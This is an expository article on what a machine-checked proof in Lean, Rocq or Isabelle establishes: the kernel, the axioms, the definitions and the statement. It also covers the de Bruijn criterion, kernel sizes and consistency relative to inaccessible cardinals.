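# The trusted base of a machine-checked proof: statement, definitions, axioms and kernel

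## What a proof assistant does and what its verdict says

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. People or other programs write the definitions, statements and proofs in it. Well-known proof assistants include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Each implements one fixed logic, a list of axioms and rules explicit enough for a computer to decide whether a step obeys them. *The internals of Lean* (Floris van Doorn, 2024) contrasts proof assistants with computer algebra systems, which compute quickly and are right most of the time, and with automated theorem provers, which take a statement and search for a proof. The user of a proof assistant supplies both the statement and the proof, and the program checks that the proof establishes the statement.

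Mathematicians want machine-checked proofs because checking a long proof by reading it is slow and people miss errors. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. About two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, and Wiles spent a year closing it, according to *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the AI company Anthropic's 2026 announcement of a machine-checked version. Programmers want machine-checked proofs to prevent bugs. *QED at Large*, a survey of verified software by Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020), reports that an automatic testing tool found 79 bugs in the compiler GCC and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert, a C compiler with a Rocq proof of its correctness.

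A machine check is therefore very valuable, but it establishes less than the phrase "computer-verified" suggests. The easiest way to see this is to follow one theorem through the whole process.

### Fermat's Last Theorem as a line of Lean

Fermat's claim is that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, a documentation page from a long-running project to formalize the proof, has the traditional statement in Lean. Here it is with a shorter name and with the exponent first, which changes nothing in the mathematics:

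```
theorem fermat
    (n : ℕ) (hn : n > 2) (x y z : ℕ+) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

The first word announces a theorem and the second is its name, which has no logical force at all (any unused name would do). The brackets introduce the things the theorem talks about. A colon inside a bracket reads roughly as "is a": x, y and z are positive integers, for which Lean's library uses the symbol ℕ+, and n is a natural number, ℕ, a type that in Lean starts at 0. The bracket `(hn : n > 2)` looks the same but holds an assumption. It gives the name `hn` to a proof that n exceeds 2, and whoever wants to use the theorem later has to supply such a proof. After the last colon comes the conclusion, in which `^` is the power operation, `+` is addition, and `a ≠ b` abbreviates "if a = b, then False", where False is a statement that has no proof unless something has gone badly wrong. Written out as a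 single formula, the theorem is

∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → ∀ x y z : ℕ+, (xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ → False).

Small changes to this line can make it false. With ℕ in place of ℕ+, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample. Without `hn`, 3² + 4² = 5² is a counterexample. If x, y and z range over the real numbers, 1³ + 1³ = (∛2)³ is a counterexample. The last two examples come from the documentation of Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, in a copy hosted by HepLean.

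### From typed text to accepted theorem

Between the user's keystrokes and the acceptance of a theorem, van Doorn distinguishes four stages: parsing, elaboration, tactic execution and kernel checking.

Parsing sorts out the notation. The elaborator, the part of the proof assistant that turns the user's text into fully explicit formulas and proofs, then fills in everything the user left out. In ordinary mathematical writing, + means one thing between real numbers and another between infinite cardinals, and readers work out which from context. Lean uses types for this. Every term in Lean has a type, and the 3 of type ℕ and the 3 of type ℝ are different objects, even though a standard map takes the first to the second. In the Fermat statement, the elaborator finds that x has type ℕ+ and n has type ℕ, searches a database of registered operations, and selects the power operation that raises a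 positive integer to a natural exponent. It reads the 2 in `n > 2` as a natural number because n is one. The resulting formula is far longer than the line the user typed, and the rest of the process works on that formula.

Users seldom write a complete formal proof by hand. They write a script of tactics, which are small programs that each build part of a proof. One tactic might perform a single rewriting step, while another handles routine algebra. A tactic can finish the proof, leave the user with new goals, or fail with an error. A successful script produces a proof term, which is a complete formal proof stored as an object that a program can check. These terms are usually huge and unreadable, but Ringer and colleagues print one from Rocq that is short enough to follow. It proves that appending the empty list to any list gives back the same list. The one-line script amounts to "use induction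 on the list, simplify, rewrite with the induction hypothesis". The resulting term is a function that takes a list and applies the induction principle for lists to the property in question, a proof of it for the empty list, and a function that turns a proof for one list into a proof for a list with one more element.

A proof can be a function because of the Curry–Howard correspondence, which Lean and Rocq both rely on. *Construction-Verification* (2026), a paper on a Lean benchmark, describes a proposition as a type, a proof of it as a term of that type, and verification as type checking. A proof of "A implies B" is then a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B.

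Now the kernel, the part of the proof assistant that decides whether a proof follows the rules of its logic, can do its work. It takes the proof term, computes the type of that term, and compares the result with the statement of the theorem. The Fermat example shows how mechanical this is. Imperial College London's project deduces the traditional statement from Mathlib's version, which concerns nonzero natural numbers. Call Mathlib's version F and the traditional one G, and shorten the names of the two earlier results to `bridge`, a proof of F → G, and `wiles`, a proof of F. The proof term for G is then essentially `bridge wiles`, one function applied to one argument. The kernel

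1. looks up `bridge` and finds the type F → G,
2. looks up `wiles` and finds the type F,
3. confirms that F is what `bridge` needs as its input, so that `bridge wiles` has type G,
4. compares G with the statement the user declared, and accepts.

The comparisons in steps 3 and 4 allow for computation, so 2 + 2 and 4 count as the same because the first evaluates to the second. The check requires no insight into number theory. If a faulty tactic had produced a term of some other type, the comparison would have failed and the kernel would have rejected the proof, so users do not have to trust tactics.

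When Lean accepts a theorem, it adds it to the environment, which holds all the definitions, axioms and theorems accepted so far, including those imported from libraries. Later proofs can cite the theorem by name, which makes large developments possible. It also means that the kernel doesn't recheck the proof of `wiles` when it checks `bridge wiles`. Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry` and treats the gap as an axiom. If the proof of `wiles` contains such a gap, the four steps above go through exactly as before. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, the editor still puts the blue double check marks of an accepted theorem beside the new one, because the gap is in a theorem it depends on.

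Isabelle and the HOL systems achieve the same result somewhat differently. In Isabelle/HOL, a theorem is a value of a special type, and only the axioms and inference rules can produce values of that type. The system does not normally keep a proof term.

### The verdict as a conditional

Logicians have a notation for what the kernel has established:

E ⊢ t : S

E is the environment, t is the proof term, and S is the statement in its elaborated form, the long explicit formula. The colon means "has type", as in the Lean code, which by the correspondence above amounts to "is a proof of". The turnstile ⊢ stands for derivability by the rules of the logic. The whole expression means that in this logic, with these definitions and axioms, the term t proves the formula S.

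The Lean Language Reference explains check marks similarly. They indicate that Lean has elaborated the statement using the notation and registered operations in effect in the file and its imports. They also indicate that the kernel has accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms declared there.

Everything to the left of the turnstile is a condition, and changing it can change what the verdict establishes even when t and S look the same on the screen. For example, someone could define `^` in E so that xⁿ equals 1 for every x and n. The Fermat line would then have a very short correct proof, because 1 + 1 ≠ 1.

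*Construction-Verification* describes a theorem with a checked proof as true "relative to the consistency of the system", where consistency means that the logic cannot prove False. This is a bit too generous for an arbitrary statement, since a consistent set of axioms can still prove things that are false, but it is enough for Fermat's Last Theorem. If some positive integers x, y, z and some n > 2 satisfied the equation, Lean could carry out the arithmetic as a formal proof that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. Combined with the accepted theorem, this would give a proof of False. So no counterexample exists if the logic and its axioms are consistent, the kernel follows them, and `+` and `^` have their usual meanings.

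In exchange, the user doesn't have to read the proof t. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) states that a proof that passes the kernel establishes its statement "without any need to read the proof itself". Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, and hardly anyone would try to read a proof that long.

### The trusted base and its four parts

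If nobody has to read t, people must rely on something else, which computer security calls the trusted computing base. According to Ringer and colleagues, Rushby introduced this concept in 1981. The idea is that the security of a whole system may reduce to the security of some of its components, so that if those behave as expected, the rest cannot do harm. Researchers on verified software then applied the idea to correctness instead of security.

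People who write about proof assistants often use the term for the kernel alone. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, do so, and van Doorn likewise calls the kernel the trusted codebase. That is reasonable as long as the question is which code to worry about, but code is only part of what can mislead a reader. In the wider sense, which is the useful one here, the trusted base of a theorem is everything whose failure could make an accepted theorem false or make it mean something other than what its reader believes. It has four parts:

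- The kernel may contain a programming error and accept a term that does not prove the statement, in the worst case a "proof" of False.
- The axioms may be false or contradict one another, so that a flawless derivation starts from something nobody should grant.
- A definition may describe a different object from the one its name suggests, in which case the proof is correct and about the wrong thing.
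- The statement may fail to express the informal claim, for example because it carries an extra hypothesis that nothing can satisfy.

Each part of the trusted base corresponds to part of the notation, and t is the only letter that falls outside it. S is the statement, E contains the axioms and definitions, and the kernel checks the relation written as the turnstile.

Trusting the kernel means trusting more than its source code, because it runs as a compiled program on a physical machine. Van Doorn's list for the "really paranoid" includes the compiler, the hardware and the absence of cosmic rays. Ordinary software bugs are a likelier problem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, opens with a screenshot in which Lean 4.33.1 shows check marks beside a bogus proof of the theorem. The Lean bug that made this possible affected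 every stable version up to 4.33.1 and is fixed in 4.34.0-rc1.

### Whether the proof is valid, and what the theorem means

The Lean Language Reference tells users to separate two questions: whether the theorem has a valid proof, and what its statement means. Pollack had already drawn this distinction in 1998, according to a summary by Ringer and colleagues. Whether the proof is derivable in the given system is a purely formal question, which a computer can reduce to trust in a proof checker. Whether the proof has its purported meaning, as people express that meaning outside any formal system, is an informal question. Pollack thought the informal part rests on people's acceptance of earlier mathematics, which they may trust partly because it is so widely accepted.

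A faulty kernel makes the answer to the first question unreliable, and a faulty definition or statement does the same to the second. Axioms fall between the two, because the kernel can check whether t derives S from them but not whether they deserve belief.

A proof can be valid without establishing the intended theorem. Avigad and colleagues give the example of a file that defines an operation `mul` and proves that `mul x y = mul y x` for all integers x and y. If `mul` is not actually multiplication, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't show that multiplication is commutative. They note that library authors guard against this by proving that a defined object has all the properties people expect of it. This is good evidence that the definition is right, though a person still has to decide which properties to expect.

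Checking that a formal statement captures the intended theorem takes real work on serious projects. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) formalized a result from quantum complexity theory and used a separate program to confirm that the proved theorem matched an independently written target statement. The kernel could not check whether that target captured the informal theorem, so the team and a coauthor of the original mathematical paper reviewed the statement and every definition underneath it, down to Lean's primitives, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended hypotheses. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press, the Lean and Mathlib communities also checked the wording of the statement separately from the proof when they examined a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

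With the traditional Fermat statement, a reader can mostly work out the second answer from three short lines, provided ℕ+, `+` and `^` mean what they appear to mean. Other wordings require more reading. Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, an entry in a collection of problems, states the theorem as `fermat_last_theorem : FermatLastTheorem`. This statement is a single name, so a reader has to look up Mathlib's definition to know what a proof would establish.

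## The de Bruijn criterion: proofs that a small program can check

Readers can ignore the proof term t in E ⊢ t : S only because a program has checked it, and programs have bugs. The usual answer goes back to the Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn, who started work around 1966 on what he called a justification system. His *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* compares an automatic theorem prover to a professor, who does the harder work but may choose his topics, and a justification system to a student, who invents nothing and has to digest whatever he is given.

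De Bruijn's own system was Automath, a language for writing mathematics in enough detail that a computer can check it. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, call it the first working theorem prover. They also credit it with inspiring the calculus of constructions, an ancestor of Rocq's logic. Automath treated proofs as objects with types, as Lean and Rocq do now, so the machine checked a proof the same way it checked a number.

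In the 1970s L.S. van Benthem Jutting translated all of Edmund Landau's textbook *Grundlagen der Analysis* into Automath. According to *A study of Landau's Grundlagen der Analysis and AUTOMATH*, the original verifier later disappeared along with the computer it ran on, because it was written in a low-level language. Freek Wiedijk recovered the Automath text in 1992 and some years later wrote a new checker in C, which the *aut 4.1 manual* documents. So anyone who doubts the 1970s verifier can run a different program on the same proofs.

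### Two wordings of the criterion

In a 1997 article, *The Impact of the Lambda Calculus in Logic and Computer Science*, Henk Barendregt turned this possibility into a requirement and named it after de Bruijn. In the passage that *On Kernel Size* quotes, he asks for public proof objects in a formalism such that "a reasonably simple proof-checker can verify them". A person should then be able to verify the checker's program by hand.

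In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk later gave a shorter version, in which a system satisfies the criterion if it offers "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". This version drops the explicit demand for public proofs, though checking a proof independently seems to require access to it.

Many people use the term even more loosely. The Rocq reference manual explains the criterion as keeping "a small and well delimited trusted code base" inside a proof assistant that may be much more complex. A program with a small kernel can meet this version of the criterion without ever outputting a proof that another program could check, which Barendregt's version requires.

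### The argument

The case for the criterion has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Finding a proof is hard, and anything at all may do it.
2. Checking a finished formal proof is mechanical.
3. A program that does the checking can be short.
4. A sceptic can read a short program, or write another one.
5. So nobody has to trust whatever found the proof.

The first premise, that no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, is a theorem for any reasonably rich logic. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) conclude in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* that no prover of bounded size is general enough. Programmers therefore keep adding features until the prover can prove the theorems they want, which makes it large, ugly and hard to audit.

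Barendregt and Wiedijk point out that whether p is a proof of A is decidable, even though whether A has a proof is not, because each step only has to match one of a few explicit rules. This also supports premise 3, since a proof may take up megabytes while the rules, and hence the program, stay the same size. But a checker isn't always smaller than the proofs it checks. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, reports J Moore's remark that, until Shankar used the prover Nqthm to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so anyone who wanted to believe them would have done better to read them.

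Premise 4 relies on human readers, who follow the mechanism that checks proofs instead of the proof itself. Pollack argues that for a simple enough logic and programming language this takes no more reading than an ordinary mathematical proof. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, explains that people check complicated products with tools and then need to check the tools, so the last tool must be simple for the regress to end.

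A well-known objection to machine-checked proofs comes from a 1979 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis. They thought that ordinary theorems gain credibility gradually, as mathematicians read, use and re-prove them, but that machine-checked proofs cannot, so one either believes them blindly or not at all. Pollack agrees about ordinary theorems but not about machine-checked proofs. If the proof is available, other people can check it with other programs, and confidence grows with each independent check. The social process still exists, but it works on checkers instead of arguments. This seems right, provided somebody actually writes the other checkers and runs them.

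Pollack thinks a fault in the hardware, compiler or operating system is unlikely to make a checker accept a bad proof, and he finds it unbelievable that the same mistake would occur on independent platforms. A bug in the checker itself is more worrying because it would be present on every platform. He also concedes that belief in a machine-checked proof rests on empirical knowledge about physical machines, which ordinary mathematics doesn't need. De Bruijn didn't see a way to get an absolute guarantee either, but he considered computers better than people in every respect at this kind of checking.

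### A checker for implication

A logic whose only connective is implication is small enough to check by hand. Its formulas are letters such as A and B, together with everything of the form X → Y, where X and Y are formulas. A proof term is a variable x, a function λx : X. t, or an application t u. The function λx : X. t takes an assumed proof x of X and returns t. A context is a list of named assumptions. There are three rules:

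- **Assumption.** If the context contains x : X, then x proves X.
- **Introduction.** If t proves Y once x : X joins the context, then λx : X. t proves X → Y.
- **Elimination.** If t proves X → Y and u proves X, then t u proves Y.

Barendregt and Wiedijk have the same rules for implication in their table of predicate logic. As a program they come to a few lines:

```
infer(ctx, x)         = the formula that ctx lists for x;
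                        reject if there is none
infer(ctx, λx : X. t) = X → infer(ctx with x : X added, t)
infer(ctx, t u)       = Y, if infer(ctx, t) is X → Y
                           and infer(ctx, u) is X;
                        otherwise reject
check(t, S)           = accept if infer(empty, t) is S;
                        otherwise reject
```

The formula A → (B → A) says that if A holds, then it still holds on the further assumption B. A proof must take a proof of A, then a proof of B, and return a proof of A. The term λa : A. λb : B. a does exactly this. To check it, the program

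1. starts with an empty context, meets the outer function and adds a : A,
2. meets the inner function and adds b : B,
3. looks up the variable a and finds A,
4. leaves the inner function with the result B → A,
5. leaves the outer function with the result A → (B → A),
6. compares this with the declared statement, finds the same formula and accepts.

Now suppose a buggy tactic produces λa : A. λb : B. b. Step 3 then gives B, so the final result is A → (B → B). The comparison in step 6 fails because the term is a valid proof of a different statement. A worse tactic might produce λa : A. λb : B. a b. The program finds that a proves A, which is a single letter and not an implication, so it rejects the application immediately.

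A bug in the checker, by contrast, can make every formula provable. Suppose the programmer forgets the test `infer(ctx, u) is X`. The term λx : B. x correctly proves B → B, and the broken program lets a user apply it to anything, including λa : A. a, which proves A → A. The program then accepts the result as a proof of B, and B can be any formula. But a careful reader of an eight-line program has a good chance of noticing the omission.

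The program also has to run on the finished proof and the original statement. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a teaching system in which a 234-line Python checker does this for arithmetic, with rules for quantifiers, equality and induction as well as implication. Its developers had learned from a sibling project, Lambda Lab, which relied on its tactic layer to report whether a proof was complete. A 2026 audit found that Lambda Lab's interactive builder could report success for Peirce's law, ((A → B) → A) → A, which is provable in classical logic but not with the three rules above. In Peano Lab, the session keeps the original goal separately, and the checker compares the finished term with that goal.

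### Theorems without stored proofs

In 1972, Robin Milner's proof assistant Stanford LCF stored every proof in memory. It ran on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte, and proofs easily filled it. For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner found a way to perform the steps of a proof without recording them. HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle all descend from this design.

His solution was the special theorem type that Isabelle/HOL still uses, with one kernel function for each rule. For the logic of implication, one function takes a formula X and returns the theorem X ⊢ X, meaning that X follows from X. Another takes a theorem with conclusion Y and a formula X, removes X from the assumptions if it is there, and returns a theorem with conclusion X → Y. A third performs elimination. The earlier example then goes

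```
assume A               gives   A ⊢ A
introduce B            gives   A ⊢ B → A
introduce A            gives     ⊢ A → (B → A)
```

At the end the system keeps only the last of the three lines. A tactic can call these functions in any order, and a bad tactic may fail or prove a useless theorem. It can't produce ⊢ A → B, because no sequence of calls returns that value and the language blocks every other way of making a theorem. This protection is only as good as the programming language, and Pollack observes that a checker in this style depends on non-trivial properties of the language's type system.

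Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, says in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) that LCF systems do not satisfy the de Bruijn criterion. He regards the LCF architecture as an alternative to it. In his view, the great merit of stored proofs is that someone who completely distrusts the supplier can write their own checker, and then has to trust only that program and the logic. An LCF system delivers no stored proof, so the sceptic has to trust its kernel. Wiedijk's *Proof Checking the Proof Checker* nevertheless lists the LCF systems HOL Light, HOL4, ProofPower and Isabelle among the major proof assistants that satisfy the criterion.

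Much of this disagreement is about wording, since Wiedijk has in mind the small kernel and Paulson the stored proof. By default, however, a person who distrusts HOL Light cannot check one of its theorems without running HOL Light. A system that performs every primitive step can also write each step to a file, which makes such a check possible but takes up storage. So an LCF system can offer the "possibility" in Barendregt and Wiedijk's wording, even if its users rarely make use of it.

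De Bruijn favored keeping the proof. He complained about systems that fill a gap in a proof and then throw the result away, calling them "black box systems" and slightly at odds with the ethics of justification. Paulson finds this attitude a little smug, given how many tricks Rocq users employ to keep their own proof objects small. He would add a readable proof script to either design. Mathematicians who don't trust computers will get nothing from a kernel or an independent checker, but they can read a script. A readable script may also expose a wrong definition, because the steps won't follow the expected reasoning.

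The distinction between storing and discarding proofs is also not sharp. Andrej Bauer, on his blog Mathematics and Computation (2016), argues that Rocq and Agda store proofs only in an implicit form, and that what people need is efficient communication and verification of proofs. As Pollack had already described, a proof term in the calculus of constructions leaves out the steps in which the checker evaluates expressions to see that two formulas agree, so the checker has to reconstruct them. Leaving out more steps makes the proof smaller but gives the checker more work.

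### What counts as small

Published line counts give a first impression of kernel size. Wiedijk's counts date from some time after 2006, so they show how the systems compared then, and the kernels may have changed size since.

| Checker | Logic | Lines of code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peano Lab | first-order arithmetic | 234 | Peano Lab |
| HOL Light | higher-order logic | 700 | Wiedijk |
| Proof-carrying code checker | LF, a logical framework | 803, plus 1,865 of axioms and definitions | Appel and colleagues |
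| Isabelle | higher-order logic | 5,000 | Wiedijk |
| HOL4 | higher-order logic | 6,000 | Wiedijk |
| ProofPower | higher-order logic | 7,000 | Wiedijk |
| Coq (now Rocq) | type theory | 14,000 | Wiedijk |

HOL Light and ProofPower implement essentially the same logic, but one kernel is ten times the size of the other. A kernel's line count therefore reflects programming style and engineering at least as much as logic.

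Line counts also depend on what people include. Appel and colleagues built their checker for proof-carrying code, in which a supplier sends a program together with a proof that it is safe to run. They counted the parser (428 lines) and used no library functions, because a library bug could also let a bad proof through. Checking types and comparing terms took only 167 lines. Peano Lab's 234-line checker, by contrast, depends on the whole Python language. A Python object can redefine equality so that it compares as equal to anything, which the checker must specifically guard against.

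Wiedijk cites a rate of about two bugs per thousand lines for production software and about 0.1 for NASA's space missions. At those rates, 14,000 lines would contain between 1.4 and 28 bugs, and 700 lines between 0.07 and 1.4. These figures are very rough, since experts examine kernels unusually closely and most bugs would not let anyone prove False. They suggest that size matters, but not that there is a threshold. *On Kernel Size* proposes about 441 lines as the upper limit for a candidate "bug free" program, assuming 20 bugs per thousand lines. At that rate, a program of 441 lines would have almost nine bugs on average and about a 1 in 7,400 chance of having none.

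One can also count the rules of the logic. Pollack counts 108 for Nuprl, a proof assistant based on type theory, with several pages of side conditions, and finds this hard to believe in. But the same logic can look simple or complicated depending on how it is presented. He struggled with the 17 rules of the Edinburgh Logical Framework until he saw that he could translate it into part of the calculus of constructions, which has 8 rules.

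A checker with few rules may still have to do a lot of work. One of those 8 rules lets it replace a formula by another that evaluates to the same thing. This check always terminates in principle but may take impractically long. Barendregt and Wiedijk call the general idea the Poincaré principle, by which the system requires no proof of certain equations because an algorithm can settle them. They admit that this makes the criterion harder to meet, since the algorithm becomes part of the trusted program, but they argue that the basic steps of computation are simple.

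The alternative is to write out every step, but the proof then quickly becomes very long. In the proof of the four colour theorem (every map needs at most four colours), a computer checks 633 configurations involving millions of cases. Even arithmetic is long when written out. Appel and colleagues added 55 lines of code to their checker to build in arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, and estimated that this saved millions of lines of axioms. Pollack suggests a compromise in which the proof contains hints about how to carry out a comparison, so that the checker doesn't have to search for a way to do it, though the hints may themselves be prohibitively large.

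Bauer goes further in a later post on Mathematics and Computation (2016). He argues that a checker should allow general computation in its trusted core, and asks why anyone who doesn't trust a computer to compute would trust it to verify. This is a fair reply to someone who worries about the processor, but a weaker one to someone who worries about code, because somebody has to read the trusted code, and a fast evaluator for a general language is a much bigger program than the one that checks implications.

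### Why type theories need larger kernels

In higher-order logic, types are simple labels such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers". A type can't mention a particular number, so the kernel can compare two types by looking at their symbols. The equation 2 + 2 = 4 needs a proof like any other theorem, and tactics outside the kernel assemble that proof from small steps. The logic is also compact. The core that Appel and colleagues encode has ten constructors and six axioms, and they define "and", "or" and equality from those.

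The type theories of Lean and Rocq allow types that depend on values, for example the type of lists of length n. If a function takes a list of length 4 and is given one of length 2 + 2, the kernel has to evaluate 2 + 2 to check whether the types match. It therefore contains an evaluator, which has to be fast for large proofs. These systems also let users declare new inductive types, such as trees, each with its own constructors and its own form of recursion. The kernel must check every declaration, because a badly formed one can lead to a contradiction. The HOL systems avoid this check by building such types out of existing ones in code outside the kernel.

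But dependent types alone don't explain the 14,000 lines, since LF has them too and a 167-line program was enough to check it. Wiedijk also mentions a program of a few hundred lines that Bruno Barras extracted from a formalization of Coq's theory. It can recheck many Coq proofs, but according to Wiedijk nobody uses it in practice. Much of the official kernel's size comes from supporting more features and running faster.

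Small checkers can also be fast. In *Small, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting*, Färber (2021) reimplemented part of the kernel of Dedukti, a framework for checking proofs from many proof assistants. His program ran faster than the original on all five datasets he tried. Dedukti users express a logic partly through rewrite rules. Färber's program does not verify that those rules terminate and give consistent results, so someone has to establish that separately.

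### Bad axioms and wrong statements

Even a checker with no bugs accepts false theorems if its logic is unsound. Appel and colleagues show how easy it is to write such a logic. If it declares a constant `invalid` that counts as a proof of every formula, then `invalid` is a proof of False. The checker would be correct to accept this proof, since it follows the rules. Similarly, the miniature checker accepts k as a proof of B if someone starts it with k : B in the context instead of an empty context.

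A small checker also does not help with the meaning of S. In the safety theorem of Appel and colleagues, S is the claim that a program for the Sparc processor never executes an illegal instruction or touches forbidden memory, and stating it meant defining what each instruction does. They had set out to build the smallest useful proof checker they could, and those definitions, with the axioms, took up 1,865 of the 2,668 lines that a sceptic has to read in the trusted base, or 70%.

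## The logic and the program inside the kernel

"Trust the kernel" is the usual short answer to what a machine-checked proof depends on. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaborative formalization in Lean, has a typical version: readers can trust a proof that Lean has verified "modulo the correctness of the kernel implementation". The slogan runs together three claims that need quite different evidence:

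- **The logic is consistent.** Its rules and axioms do not allow a proof of False.
- **The program implements the logic.** If the kernel accepts t as a proof of S, then t really does prove S under the rules.
- **The machine runs the program faithfully.** The compiler, the runtime system and the hardware do what the source code says.

Suppose a screen shows an accepted proof of False. If the machine is faithful, the program as written accepts that proof. If the program also implements the logic, the logic derives False and is inconsistent. An accepted proof of False is therefore impossible if the machine is faithful, the program implements the logic, and the logic is consistent, but any two of these claims are not enough to rule it out.

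*Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026), which uses Lean to study arguments by Spinoza, shows how easily people confuse the logic with the program that implements it. It assumes that "Lean 4's kernel is consistent" and cites a 2019 theorem in support. But that theorem is about a logic described on paper, and it would remain true even if the kernel accepted every proof it was given.

### Why a consistency proof needs an outside assumption

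The standard way to prove a logic consistent is to build a model, which means interpreting its formulas as mathematical objects so that every provable formula is true. This is easy for the logic of implication in the miniature checker. We can interpret each letter as a set with one element or none, and X → Y as the set of functions from X to Y. If X has an element and Y is empty, there are no such functions. In every other case there is exactly one, since mathematicians count one function out of the empty set. "Non-empty" therefore behaves like "true".

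Each proof term now names an element of the set for its formula. In the elimination rule, for instance, t is a function from X to Y and u is an element of X, so t u is an element of Y. If B stands for the empty set, a proof term would have no element to name, so B cannot be proved without assumptions.

This argument needs only a few facts about very small sets. Stronger logics need more, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let T be a logic whose proofs a computer can check and which can express basic arithmetic. Proofs can be encoded as numbers, so "T has no proof of False" becomes a statement about numbers, Con(T). The theorem says that if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T). In outline:

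1. Gödel constructs a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G".
2. If T proved G, it could check that proof and so prove "T proves G", which contradicts G. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G.
3. T can carry out step 2 itself, so T proves Con(T) → G.
4. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

A weaker logic can't prove Con(T) either, because T proves everything the weaker logic proves. Anyone who proves Lean's logic consistent must therefore use at least one assumption that Lean's logic cannot prove. Even a proof of Con(T) inside T would not be reassuring, since an inconsistent logic proves everything, including its own consistency.

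Logicians can prove that a theory T is consistent relative to another theory, meaning that if the other theory is consistent, then so is T. This is useful when people have more experience with the other theory.

For higher-order logic, the logic of Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light, the outside assumption becomes necessary with the axiom of infinity. Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL*, defined a version of this logic as data inside Isabelle/HOL and investigated what Isabelle/HOL can prove about it. Without an axiom of infinity, the defined logic has a model with one individual and two truth values. There are 4 functions from truth values to truth values, 16 functions from those to truth values, and so on, so every type is finite. Plain Isabelle/HOL proves this version consistent. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because a logic with such a model cannot express arithmetic.

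Under the axiom of infinity, some function from individuals to individuals never takes the same value twice and yet misses some individual. No finite set has such a function, so the finite model no longer works. To prove the logic with this axiom consistent, Benzmüller and Kirchner had to add to Isabelle/HOL an axiom postulating a larger universe of sets. The extension is modest by the standards of set theory, since every type in their model lies within finitely many power-set steps above the natural numbers. Similarly, in 2006 John Harrison proved the HOL Light kernel without infinity sound and consistent in ordinary HOL Light, but needed an extra axiom about a large universe for the kernel with infinity.

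### Lean's logic and inaccessible cardinals

Lean's logic is much stronger, mainly because every type in Lean has a type. ℕ belongs to `Type 0`, `Type 0` belongs to `Type 1`, and so on forever. Each of these universes is closed under the usual constructions. For example, if A and B are in `Type 0`, the type of functions from A to B is too. A model in set theory needs a set for `Type 0` that is closed in the same way, a larger one for `Type 1` that contains the first set as an element, and so on.

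Inaccessible cardinals supply these sets. A cardinal is the size of a set, and an uncountable cardinal κ is inaccessible if it meets two conditions:

- a set smaller than κ always has fewer than κ subsets, and
- combining fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ, always gives a set smaller than κ.

The size of ℕ meets both conditions, since a finite set has finitely many subsets and finitely many finite sets have a finite union. It is not inaccessible only because it is countable. An inaccessible cardinal is thus out of reach from the smaller infinite sizes, just as infinity is from the finite numbers. The sets built up from the empty set in fewer than κ stages satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. So if κ exists, ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC therefore cannot prove that κ exists unless ZFC is inconsistent. *Global Choice without Excluded Middle in Dependent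 Type Theory* (2026) uses one inaccessible cardinal per universe and describes this as the standard construction.

In his 2019 master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, Mario Carneiro used a model of this kind to prove that Lean's logic with its standard axioms is consistent if ZFC is consistent together with an infinite list of axioms stating that there is at least one inaccessible cardinal, at least two, and so on for every finite number n. A Lean proof is finite and mentions finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of the axioms on this list. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) reproduces the thesis's abstract.

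The thesis also notes that this assumption is optimal, because Lean can construct models of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals for every n. In particular, Lean proves that ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal is consistent. If Lean's consistency followed from this by an ordinary argument, Lean could prove its own consistency. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* states the bound as a single inaccessible cardinal, which is too low.

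According to *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026), a type theory like Rocq's can prove that ZF (ZFC set theory without the axiom of choice) is consistent if it also assumes that every statement is true or false. ZF therefore cannot prove the consistency of the type theory with this added assumption.

Relative consistency is enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, because a finite calculation would expose any counterexample, but not for the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many primes p have p + 2 prime as well. If the conjecture is false, there is a last pair, but there may be no finite calculation that shows it is the last. A consistent logic might therefore prove the conjecture even if it is false. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, give the example of ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, so is this theory, yet it proves a false statement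 about numbers.

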